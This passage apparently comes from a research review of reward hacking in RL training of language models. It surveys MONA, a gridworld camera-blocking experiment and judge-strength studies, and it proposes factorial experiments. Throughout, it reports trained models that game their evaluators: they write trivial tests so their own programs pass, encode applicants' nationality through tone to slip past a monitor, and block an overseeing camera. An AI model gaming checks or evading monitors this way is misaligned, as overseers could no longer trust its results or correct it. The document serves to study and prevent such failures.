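Under the judge account only the rows should differ, and under the gap account only the columns should. If both differ, the policy's strength may matter somewhat throughout, or only after the policy overtakes the judge. A fifth cell, pairing the judge of strength 4 with the policy of strength 2, would distinguish these possibilities. Increasing the judge's lead from one unit to two should help if the policy's strength matters throughout, and make no difference if it matters only after the policy overtakes the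 judge.

Very weak judges are hard to use in practice. Wang rejected a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge because its AUC was only 0.58, and the weakest judges that qualified ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. The task should therefore be much easier to check than to solve, so that a judge can give useful feedback even if it is a worse solver than the policy, as human raters often were in RLHF.

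The evaluators should stay frozen during these runs, although developers often retrain theirs on the policy's latest outputs. Retraining would change *J* in the middle of a run, and not always for the better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. Once a group knows how a frozen evaluator fails, it can add retraining as another cause and test whether it restores the evaluator's accuracy or only hides the errors.

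## Evaluator strength against planning horizon

Most of the policies in the last section were rewarded for one answer at a time, so an evaluator's mistake could benefit only the answer being judged. When training credits a model's actions for rewards many steps later, the model can also learn to prepare for a mistake that the evaluator will make later. According to the myopia explanation, RLHF worked because early chatbots had no incentive to prepare in this way.

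### Three meanings of length

People use "long-horizon" for three different quantities. Response length is the number of tokens in one reply. Episode length is the number of steps before the task ends. The optimization horizon, as before, is the number of later steps whose rewards are credited to the current action during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending whenever the model receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A whole reply is therefore one step, however long it is.

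| Training set-up | Response length | Steps in an episode | Later steps credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Short | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning model, rewarded for its answer to one problem | Long | 1 | 0 |
| Fifty-turn conversation, each reply rewarded separately | Short | 50 | 0 |
| Fifty-step agent task, one reward at the end | Short | 50 | Up to 49 |

Ordinary RLHF on single replies is therefore a one-step problem. The model can learn to build an argument over several paragraphs, but nothing outside the model reacts between tokens, the evaluator sees the whole reply, and there is no later score to prepare for. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still typically train on one user-facing reply at a time.

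Longer responses are harder to check, so they can weaken the evaluator without changing the optimization horizon. A study of horizon should therefore keep responses about the same length.

### What the two explanations predict

Suppose an action costs *c* in reward now and makes a later step look better than it is, adding an undeserved *g* to the later reward. The evaluator catches a share *e* of the undeserved gain. Let *w* be 1 if training credits the later reward to the action and 0 if it doesn't. Training then favours the action only if

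$$w\,(1-e)\,g > c$$

With *c* = 0.1 and *g* = 1, an evaluator that catches half of the gain leaves 0.5, which exceeds *c*, so training reinforces the action when *w* is 1. An evaluator that catches 95% leaves only 0.05, which is too little to reinforce it. When *w* is 0, training never favours the action, however poor the evaluator. Either a strong enough evaluator or a *w* of 0 is therefore enough to prevent this kind of exploit. If the exploit's gain arrives in the same step, *w* drops out of the formula and only the evaluator can prevent it.

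The strict myopia explanation predicts failures at long horizons even with a good evaluator. This requires *e* to be low for preparations spread over several steps, although the same evaluator catches nearly everything within a single reply. That could happen, and Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until the game was over. The strict evaluator-advantage explanation predicts that weakening the evaluator causes failures even when the horizon is one step.

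| Explanation | Short horizon, strong evaluator | Short, weak | Long, strong | Long, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia alone | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Evaluator advantage alone | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Either is sufficient | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Both are necessary | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Changing the horizon and nothing else

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that makes it possible to change the horizon alone. In ordinary RL, the action at step *i* should maximize the expected value of

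$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

where *T* is the last step and γ discounts later rewards. Under MONA the action should maximize only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here *s_i* is the situation, *a_i* is the action, and *r^I* is the immediate reward. The term *r^A* is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what follows. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces only steps that make sense to the overseer. Rohin Shah, the advocate of the myopia explanation, is the paper's senior author.

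Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL using Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards and episodes. Ordinary RL also credited the second reward to the first step, while MONA cut each episode into single steps before updating the model.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Across ten seeds per method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the researchers'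 held-out tests. Trivial tests are correct, so they lost almost no reward at the first step. They increased reward only at the second step, and MONA does not credit that reward to the tests.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that level, and ordinary RL exceeded it without triggering the monitor. The model trained with ordinary RL had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, its summary mentioned "a very low debt-to-income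 ratio" if she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" if she was English. In all five seeds, swapping the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the score after ordinary RL and left MONA's unchanged.

In both tasks the evaluator had a blind spot and only the horizon varied, so the experiments fill only the two weak-evaluator cells. They rule out the strict evaluator-advantage explanation for exploits that need two steps, but they can't distinguish "myopia alone" from "either is sufficient". The researchers also chose tasks with such exploits, so the results are weak evidence of how common they are. In a third task, which the paper reports only in an appendix, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this and earned more, but they went back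 to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the learning set-up, which suggests that training may fail to produce a behaviour even when a long horizon gives an incentive for it.

### The monitor with its sign reversed

In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The behaviour hardly changed. After ordinary RL, the model still left nationality out of the summary and encoded it in the tone.

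They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before RL began, and that this shaped what it sampled during training. That fits the evidence, covered in the section on penalty strength, that RL reinforces only behaviour the policy samples. If summaries almost never named a nationality, the reversed monitor had almost nothing to reward.

The accident also makes it doubtful that the main result shows the model learning to evade the monitor, because the model apparently would have avoided the word "Welsh" with the monitor working in either direction. The second-step reward taught it to use nationality, and its existing habits determined how it did so. A group that crossed evaluator strength with horizon in this task might find that the monitor made no difference and wrongly conclude that evaluators don't matter. They could spot this risk by counting how often the starting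 model mentions nationality.

### Horizon against foresight in a gridworld

The experiment that most fully varies both planning horizon and oversight quality uses a toy environment called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner, and it is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The second box therefore offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra moves, and an episode lasts at most 50.

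Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backwards from the future. Starting with *V* = 0 everywhere, each round updates the value of every state *s* to

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + V(s')\big]$$

where *s*′ is the state that follows. After *M* rounds the agent acts as if only the next *M* moves counted. They include the present move in the count, so *M* = 1 is MONA and credits no later reward, while *M* = 50 is ordinary RL.

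They computed the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. For approval, they used that policy's expected future reward in each state. To imitate a worse overseer, they added random noise with standard deviation ε. They then varied *M* and ε together and recorded how often the agent failed at the task, pushed in one box, or blocked the camera.

Perfect approval did not stop the agent from hacking at long horizons. The agent did the intended task at *M* = 1, but as *M* grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Noisier approval mainly made the agent less competent at short horizons. It did the task less reliably at *M* = 1 and needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

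The long-horizon result looks like support for the strict myopia explanation, since hacking appeared under a perfect overseer. But only the overseer's foresight was perfect. The reward still paid for the second box. If a strong evaluator is one that refuses to pay for the exploit, the researchers' own calculations fill all four cells:

| Moves credited | Reward penalizes the second box | Reward pays for every box |
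|---|---|---|
| Next move only, with accurate approval | One box | One box |
| Whole episode | One box | Blocks the camera, both boxes |

The bottom-left cell is the policy they computed to produce the approval, and the top-left result follows from their proof that MONA with ideal approval is optimal. The agent fails only in the cell with neither a short horizon nor a correct reward. Either one is therefore enough in this environment, as the inequality predicts for an exploit that takes several steps.

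Approval can also be weak because it is noisy, and noisy approval can be worse than none. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9). This may be because an agent that searches many moves ahead tends to find states whose approval is too high by chance. A longer horizon would then also lead the agent to exploit the overseer's errors more. The appendix describes adding approval to the reward before planning, so an agent with a longer horizon may also add up approval from more moves. If so, the amount of approval changed along with the horizon.

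A short horizon might prevent hacking only because the agent never discovers how to block the camera. To test this, the researchers started with a neural network policy that always hacked and trained it with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so it changes what training reinforces, not only what the agent tries.

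They also varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. When the exploit needed more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without hacking. The danger therefore depends on how the horizon compares with the length of the exploit. It also need not rise steadily as the horizon grows. In a small decision problem Farquhar and colleagues constructed, looking one step ahead leads to a total reward of 91 and looking two steps ahead leads to −91. An experiment would have to test more than two horizons to show whether the danger rises steadily.

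### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve approval by checking outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish each episode from the summary and used the reward for its decision as approval. The training algorithm still credited only one step, but the model being trained quickly learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone and made more decisions that matched the biased data.

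A short horizon in the algorithm is therefore not enough to keep *w* at zero. If the reward for one step already includes what happened later, the evaluator passes the later reward back to the earlier action. The same could happen in RLHF if raters judged a reply after reading how the conversation ended.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In the second, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be when the model continues. In the third, the overseer consults a better forecaster. In the fourth, the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and in the fifth, the model finishes it there. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary RL.

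A better forecaster could reverse the usual effect of evaluator strength. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. If the traders missed the signal, the
summary would be rewarded less. Better forecasting helps if the overseer asks for a judgement of the plan, but may do harm if the overseer asks for a forecast of the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this, but a small crossed experiment could, because the predicted effect changes direction.

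MONA can't teach a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognize that it is good, and it doesn't prevent one-step exploits such as flattery. The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for present systems. MONA also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model, since a model may have acquired long-range habits or a persistent character before RL, so the myopia explanation needs an assumption about the pretrained model as well as about the horizon.

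### Zero hacking from an agent that mostly fails

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the ideal overseer with more realistic ones. The code offers five kinds of approval: the original, the original with noise, a deliberately misspecified version, a learned classifier, and the same classifier with calibrated probabilities. The learned versions score an action by the estimated probability that it is intended behaviour minus the estimated probability that it is hacking. Heath combined these kinds of approval with planning horizons of 1, 4 or no limit, so the study directly crosses evaluator strength with planning horizon.

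| | Hacks | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released results | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval, horizon 1 | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent in the seemingly safe last row must have failed at the task in about 88% of episodes, because its average return was −0.363 and an agent that achieves nothing in 50 moves scores −0.5. The best run also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. If these steps are moves in the gridworld, as is usual for PPO, the agent had played only about 30 full-length episodes. Pushing in one box is easier than blocking the camera and pushing in two, so an agent that has barely learned to push in one is very unlikely to have learned the harder strategy.

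The first two rows come from the original researchers' published data, not from new runs, so the comparison lacks a control that trains ordinary RL with the same small budget. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence about the effect of learned approval. Heath attributes the result to under-optimization and adds that most configurations had a single seed. The experiment has produced working code, but estimating an interaction between evaluator strength and planning horizon would require training the agents for longer.

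### Single replies and conversations

Baldo and colleagues come close to crossing evaluator strength with planning horizon in language models. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. In some runs they strengthened the evaluator. Every five steps, another language model looked for suspicious patterns in the highly rewarded replies and wrote penalties for them, which a judge then applied to every reply.

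With single replies and no penalties, the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The researchers then had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and gave each reply the average reward. The benchmark score again rose and then declined without penalties, but stayed high with them.

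Of the four patterns in the earlier table, this result fits "evaluator advantage alone". The weak evaluator failed in one step, and the longer horizon caused no visible failure with the stronger one. But the exploits were mostly habits that earned reward within a single reply, so horizon shouldn't matter for them. One example was opening with "Okay", which rose from almost none of the replies to about 60%. The experiment included no obvious way to gain later reward by preparing for it, and four replies may be too few for the model to find one.

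Episode length and optimization horizon also changed together. Longer episodes could have strengthened the evaluator, because the reward model had access to the policy's earlier replies and might have penalized repetition, such as a fourth "Okay" in a row. Giving several replies the same average reward also makes the training signal less specific to each reply, which could slow the discovery of exploits. Either effect could have hidden some of the harm from a longer horizon.

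Other work on reward hacking covers only single responses. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) produces reward hacking in a 3-billion-parameter model within about 50 training steps and leaves training over several turns to future work.

### Three judges and three horizons

A language-model study could separate evaluator strength from planning horizon by using the same sequence of three replies in every episode. The model writes ten tests for a programming task, then writes the program. A sandbox runs the tests and returns the results, and the model writes a report telling the user whether the program works. A frozen judge scores each reply once, when the model writes it. The judge scores the program for readability and relevance without running it, and scores the report higher when more tests pass.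 Writing easy tests therefore raises the model's score two replies later. Hidden tests, which no judge uses, serve as the gold measure.

If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three scores, the reward credited to reply *i* is

$$G_i = \sum_{k=0}^{\min(H,\;3-i)} r_{i+k}$$

with *H* = 0, 1 or 2 later replies. Every cell has the same episode length and produces the same three scores per episode, and only the way training assigns them changes. The group should rescale *G_i* to the same spread in every cell, because a sum of several scores would otherwise produce larger updates than a single score.

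The three judges can be one model with the same instructions but different evidence. When scoring the tests, the weakest judge sees only their text. The middle judge also learns whether the tests reject two programs with known faults, and the strongest learns this for ten. When scoring the report, the judges see the results of zero, two or ten extra tests of the program. None of the evidence about the tests depends on what the model being trained does afterwards, so it doesn't reintroduce the problem that made MONA fail in the loan task. Retraining a judge on known exploits would be a poor way to strengthen it. When Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons involving known exploits to their reward model's data, its accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy found mostly new exploits.

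The study would measure two failures, tests that are too easy and false claims in the report:

| Explanation | Tests too easy | False claims in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia alone | Every judge, only at *H* = 2 | No increase at *H* = 0 |
| Evaluator advantage alone | Weakest judge, at every horizon | Weakest judge, at every horizon |
| Either is sufficient, for exploits over several steps | Weakest judge, only at *H* = 2 | Weakest judge, at every horizon |

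Evaluator advantage can predict easy tests even at *H* = 0, because they are also easier to get right. Any reward for a false claim comes in the same reply, so comparing how many false claims each judge rejects shows whether the judges differ in strength. If the weakest judge rejects as many as the strongest, evaluator strength does not vary within the group.

Heath's result suggests that the group should train until most runs with the weakest judge and the longest horizon have learned to write easy tests, and then give every other cell the same amount of training. If those runs never learn to write easy tests, the group can't conclude from the other eight cells that anything protected the model. The group should also compare cells at equal KL divergence, in case a longer horizon slows learning, and record how often the starting model writes easy tests.

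The middle horizon, *H* = 1, is a control. At this horizon, the tests receive credit for the program's score but not for the report's, where passing easy tests is rewarded. If easy tests spread anyway, the cause is probably noisier updates or some other side effect of the longer horizon. In a second version, the judge could count passed tests in the program's score instead of the report's. If the model is responding to credit for later reward, easy tests should then appear at *H* = 1.

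## Why such studies are rare and what an affordable one would look like

The earlier sections proposed several crossed experiments that nobody seems to have run. Many universities can now afford to train small language models, so cost alone may not explain why.

### Rare, or only hard to find

Factorial experiments on language models are not unusual, but many look for the best recipe. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small models with five published improvements switched on or off, including a different optimizer and a different kind of attention layer, to learn which ones developers should combine. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) does much the same with four aids for AI agents that set up simulations. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crosses three levels each of output format,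 persona and urgency, which makes 27 conditions, but a new condition needs only new prompts, not a new training run.

A recipe study can find an interaction without testing an explanation. For example, Sengupta's new optimizer and new attention layers appeared to help less when combined than when used separately. This result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't count against any explanation, because Sengupta was not comparing theories that predicted different interactions.

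To test competing explanations, researchers choose the cells, or combinations of conditions, for which the explanations predict different results. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct answers, and crosses the two methods with different mixes of training problems. One hypothesis is that problems of mixed difficulty help both methods. If only GRPO gained from them, the hypothesis would be false, so the test depends on the interaction between method and problem mix. Wang's study, which pairs judges with policies, is of the same kind.

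It is hard to tell how rare these studies are. Wang's paper has neither "factorial" nor "crossed" in its title or abstract, so a search for those words could miss it. Swamy and colleagues' work on two-word summaries forms a crossed design only when a reader puts two of their results side by side. No search will find experiments that researchers abandoned or never wrote up. It is therefore safest to claim only that several studies cross two of the five causes, and that none of those in the earlier sections set out to cross three.

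### Why researchers seldom run them

Each additional cause with two levels doubles the number of cells. Five causes make 32 cells, or 96 training runs with three seeds in each. With three levels per cause, the total is 729 runs.

Running fewer seeds saves compute but raises the risk of a wrong conclusion. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a trained agent to a single rat in a maze, from which nobody would draw conclusions about the whole subspecies. They warn that the growing scale of RL experiments conflicts with the need for statistical evidence. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that runs with identical settings can differ widely, and Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion. The danger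 is greatest near a threshold, where, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn, the outcome depends on luck and a single run can mislead in either direction. Even so, Wang dropped a planned third seed for the weakest judge to stay within a compute limit.

A single run on a small model takes little compute. In *RLiD* (2026), RL runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took between 1.7 and 3.3 hours on average on an H100 GPU. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for reward hacking, trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two older A40 GPUs, and no experiment took more than 60 hours. Wang's 46 runs and the accompanying checks took about 67 A100-hours, including failed launches. Compute limits can explain why researchers don't cross five causes on frontier models, but they don't explain why so few studies cross two causes on small models.

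Pretraining is much harder to vary. Researchers can train tiny models from scratch in a synthetic world, as Askin and colleagues did, or compare models that developers have already published. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) varies both model size and post-training by comparing Meta's base and instruction-tuned models at different sizes. It warns that this comparison cannot separate RLHF from instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting, because Meta does not release the checkpoints in between.

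A cheaper method is to adjust a published model just before RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned open models such as OLMo 3 and Qwen2-7B towards or away from a target behaviour. This directly sets how often the model shows the behaviour when RL begins, but a habit just added by fine-tuning may be shallower than one learned throughout pretraining.

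Another difficulty is that the best learning rate may differ between cells. If every cell uses the same rate, an apparent interaction may only mean that the rate suits some combinations better than others. Tuning each cell separately avoids this problem but multiplies the runs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking in a model small enough to calculate every response's probability. Its main sweep covers five learning rates with ten seeds, and the researchers chose the rate separately for each arm of the comparison. Trying five rates in every cell would turn 48 runs into 240. Sengupta compromised by tuning one rate for each of two optimizers and using it for every architecture.

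If researchers pick the learning rate with the best gold reward, they will tend to pick the one that produces the least reward hacking, which removes part of the effect they want to measure. *Wrong the Same Way* instead used the smallest learning rate that came close to the best proxy reward. Whatever the tuning criterion, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on different ones.

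An interaction can also go undetected in small models because they fail or succeed in every cell. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to extend their puzzle experiments to OLMo-3-7B, but it did not yet play whole games reliably, so they could not run RL on it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models to write programs using a reward from tests that accept some wrong programs. The starting model had never solved 17 of the 20 held-out problems with the leakiest tests, so there was no improvement to lose, and training with this reward appeared to do no harm on that set.

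The explanations are also rarely precise enough to be proved wrong. People who think that RLHF worked because optimization was weak seldom say how much KL divergence would count as strong optimization. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the same problem in a debate about how language models reason, and argues that an experiment can separate hypotheses only if researchers state in advance which result would support one and count against another. *Is it RL or Data?* meets this standard by stating what result would falsify each hypothesis.

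Finally, researchers may expect more credit for a new method than for a test of old explanations. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Patterson and colleagues distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations of impressive systems, and urge researchers to understand an algorithm's properties instead of showing that it is good. Their advice suggests that most researchers don't already work that way. ICLR 2026 rejected the manuscript in which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov crossed policy and reward-model sizes, but Wang does not give the reasons, and one rejection is very weak evidence about a whole field.

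### Five causes in sixteen cells

A fractional factorial design needs fewer runs because it tests only a balanced subset of the possible combinations of levels. With five causes at two levels each, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate every main effect and every interaction between two causes, provided that interactions among three or more causes are small.

Code each cause as −1 where its safeguard is in place and +1 where it is missing. Write *O* for optimization, *P* for the prior, *H* for horizon, *E* for the evaluator and *C* for the concept. The group runs only the cells in which

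$$x_O\, x_P\, x_H\, x_E\, x_C = -1$$

The 16 cells are one with all five safeguards, ten with two missing, and five with only one left. The last five are especially useful because each explanation, taken strictly, implies that its own safeguard was enough. Each strict explanation predicts success in eight cells, and the predictions of any two explanations differ in eight.

Since every *x* is either −1 or +1, multiplying both sides by *x_H x_E x_C* gives

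$$x_O\, x_P = -\,x_H\, x_E\, x_C$$

In these 16 cells, the interaction between optimization and the prior therefore follows the same pattern, up to sign, as the three-way interaction among horizon, evaluator and concept, so no amount of data from these cells can separate the two. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Each of the ten two-way interactions is aliased with a three-way interaction, and each main effect with a four-way one. The main effects and two-way interactions are not aliased with one another. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains this property, which is called resolution V.

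Three-way interactions are quite likely in reward hacking. Suppose a model hacks in 40% of episodes when the safeguards for optimization, horizon and evaluator are all missing, and never otherwise. Hacking then appears in only two of the 16 cells, each of which is missing exactly one of the two pretraining safeguards, prior and concept. Averaged over the other causes, the failure rate is 10% with only the prior safeguard missing, 10% with only the concept safeguard missing, and 0% with both missing or both in place. The apparent interaction between the prior and the concept is (0 − 10) − (10 − 0) = −20 points, although neither has any effect.

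Two more cells would show that this result is false, whereas more seeds would only measure it more precisely. Both cells would lack the safeguards for optimization, horizon and evaluator. One would have both pretraining safeguards, and the other would have neither. If both cells also fail 40% of the time, the prior and the concept make no difference there. The group should keep at least six runs in reserve for such follow-ups. It also needs the cell with no safeguards as a control, because if each safeguard is sufficient alone, the other 16 cells will all succeed and only the control will fail.

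The 16 cells are used to estimate 16 numbers: an average, five main effects and ten interactions. With one run per cell, the fit is perfect and leaves no information about noise. Sengupta used the same kind of half-fraction and first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most of them were close to zero. A second run of every cell showed that the noise was only about a sixth of that estimate. Six interactions and one more of the five improvements then stood out from the noise.

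Results from RL probably vary more between seeds, so three runs per cell is a sensible minimum, for a total of 48. Every estimate uses all of these runs. For example, an interaction estimate has 12 runs in each combination of its two causes. If seeds vary by 5 points, as in the earlier example, its standard error is 2.9 points. Ten separate two-by-two experiments would need 480 runs for the same precision.

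### One task for all five causes

To cross the five causes, the group needs a task in which all of them can operate. The programming task from the section on planning horizon is suitable. In that task, a frozen judge scores the model's tests, program and report, and the model can exploit the scoring by writing trivial tests.

The starting model could be Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open base model that *Countdown-Code* also trained. The judge could be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was the hardest to fool in Wang's experiment. The problems could come from MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and a companion set, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per problem. If no judge sees the extra tests, they can serve as the gold measure.

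| Cause | Safeguard in place | Safeguard missing | Manipulation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | No penalty | Final KL divergence is at least three times as large without the penalty |
| Prior | Starting model writes trivial tests 1% of the time | 20% of the time | Count in 1,000 samples before RL |
| Horizon | Training credits each reply with its own score | Training also credits it with later scores | Credited rewards have the same spread in both conditions |
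| Evaluator | Judge sees how the tests perform on ten faulty programs | Judge sees only the text of the tests | On a shared sample, the first judge rejects many more trivial tests |
| Concept | Extra training text explains what good tests are for | Same amount of unrelated technical text | Explanatory text improves the model's choice between two sets of tests, at equal starting rates |

The prior and concept settings require four starting models. To make each one, the group would train the base model further on one of the two kinds of text, then fine-tune it until it writes trivial tests at the intended rate. Tice and colleagues found that text can create habits as well as concepts, so for each intended rate, the fine-tuning must bring the models trained on the two kinds of text to the same level. It should also be brief, because ordinary post-training erased the advantage of Brazilek and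 Tidmarsh's documents.

Three copies of each starting model, trained with different seeds and different samples of text, would be better than one, because any peculiarity of a single copy could look like an effect of the prior or the concept. Each of the 12 copies would start four RL runs, but those four are not independent evidence about pretraining. The group should therefore calculate its uncertainty about these two causes from the 12 copies, not the 48 runs.

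If every run took as long as the longest experiment in *Countdown-Code*, the 48 runs would occupy eight A40 GPUs for 30 days. The judge, the extra replies and the preparation of the starting models would add to this, but most runs may be shorter.

### Outcomes and a decision rule

The main outcome is the share of held-out problems for which the trained model writes trivial tests, reported in both log-odds and percentages. A set of tests could count as trivial if it accepts at least 18 of 20 faulty programs that no judge has used. The group can collect faulty programs by sampling solutions from the base model and keeping those that fail the extra tests, much as Zhang did to find problems with leaky tests.

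The group should also record how many programs pass the hidden tests and how many reports make false claims. It should measure whether the model writes trivial checks in work it never trained on, such as checking a spreadsheet, because the prediction from concept reuse is clearest there.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, a difference counts only if it is more than twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and has the same sign on a harder test set. The five-cause study could use a similar rule:

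1. The results count only if the runs with no safeguards learn the exploit and the manipulation checks succeed.
2. An explanation fails as a complete account if, in the cell where only its safeguard remains, at least two of the three runs write trivial tests for more than 20% of the problems.
3. A cause counts as unimportant in this task if the 95% interval for its main effect lies within 5 points of zero and the intervals for its interactions lie within 10.
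4. An interaction counts if its interval excludes zero, its sign is the same on harder problems, and it survives the follow-up cells.

These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them before the runs prevents anyone from adjusting them to suit the results. Testing 15 effects at the 5% level will produce 0.75 false alarms on average even if no cause matters, so the group should name two interactions in advance as its main tests. Penalty with prior and evaluator with horizon are the obvious choices because the derivations in the earlier sections predict them. The other eight interactions would be exploratory.

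### Fixing the plan in stages

Zhang's study is a good model for such a plan, although it varied only one cause. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP problems with two different rewards, one from the original tests and one from the extra tests. Zhang decided before the runs that the original tests would count as harmless on average if the model trained with them scored less than 1.5 points lower on held-out problems. The difference was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang labels each claim as confirmatory or exploratory and warns that five seeds could not reliably detect a true gap between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points.

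Wrong programs received part of the reward throughout Zhang's runs, but their share did not grow, even in a planned continuation at twice the length. An evaluator's errors therefore do not guarantee that a small model will learn to exploit them more over time. A group that started with all 48 runs could end up with 48 models that never learned the exploit, much as Heath's short runs produced agents that had hardly learned anything.

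A pilot can prevent this, but the condition for going ahead needs thought. Zhang planned to start the main runs only after a hand check of 24 sampled errors. The check failed because 8 of the 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. A replacement check also failed when evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels. Zhang admits that the second failure was predictable from figures already in the plan, and has added a rule that every such check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the instrument works.

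The same rule applies to the pilot for the five-cause study. Suppose 80% of runs with no safeguards learn the exploit. If the group requires all three pilot runs to learn it, the pilot will fail about half the time, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. If it requires at least two of the three, the pilot will succeed about 90% of the time.

Working in stages also lets researchers fix their measurements. Wang's first eight runs used a gold label that required answers in a particular format. Some policies stopped using the format, so the label counted correct answers as wrong. Wang replaced the label in the written specification for the next stage and re-scored the old runs from saved answers.

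Plans will still change, and a dated record lets readers judge the changes. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) laid out its analysis plan before a set of factorial RLHF runs and then changed the design four times. In one case, a placebo condition made the model's responses longer, so the study returned to an earlier recipe with half as many placebo training pairs.

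"Pre-registered" can mean very different things. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means the researchers saved a timestamped file with a digital fingerprint in their own project folder. This helps honest researchers keep track of what they planned, but outsiders have to trust the timestamp. The plans for *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) were public before the runs they governed, which is a stronger form of pre-registration and costs almost nothing.

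### Agents as experimenters

A study of 48 runs also needs someone to write the code, restart failed jobs and read the models' answers. AI agents can now do much of this work. Wang designed the judge study and reviewed each stage, while Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the code, launched the runs, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. This shows that one person can complete a 12-cell study with an agent. The paper does not give Wang's hours, so we don't know how much labour the agent saved.

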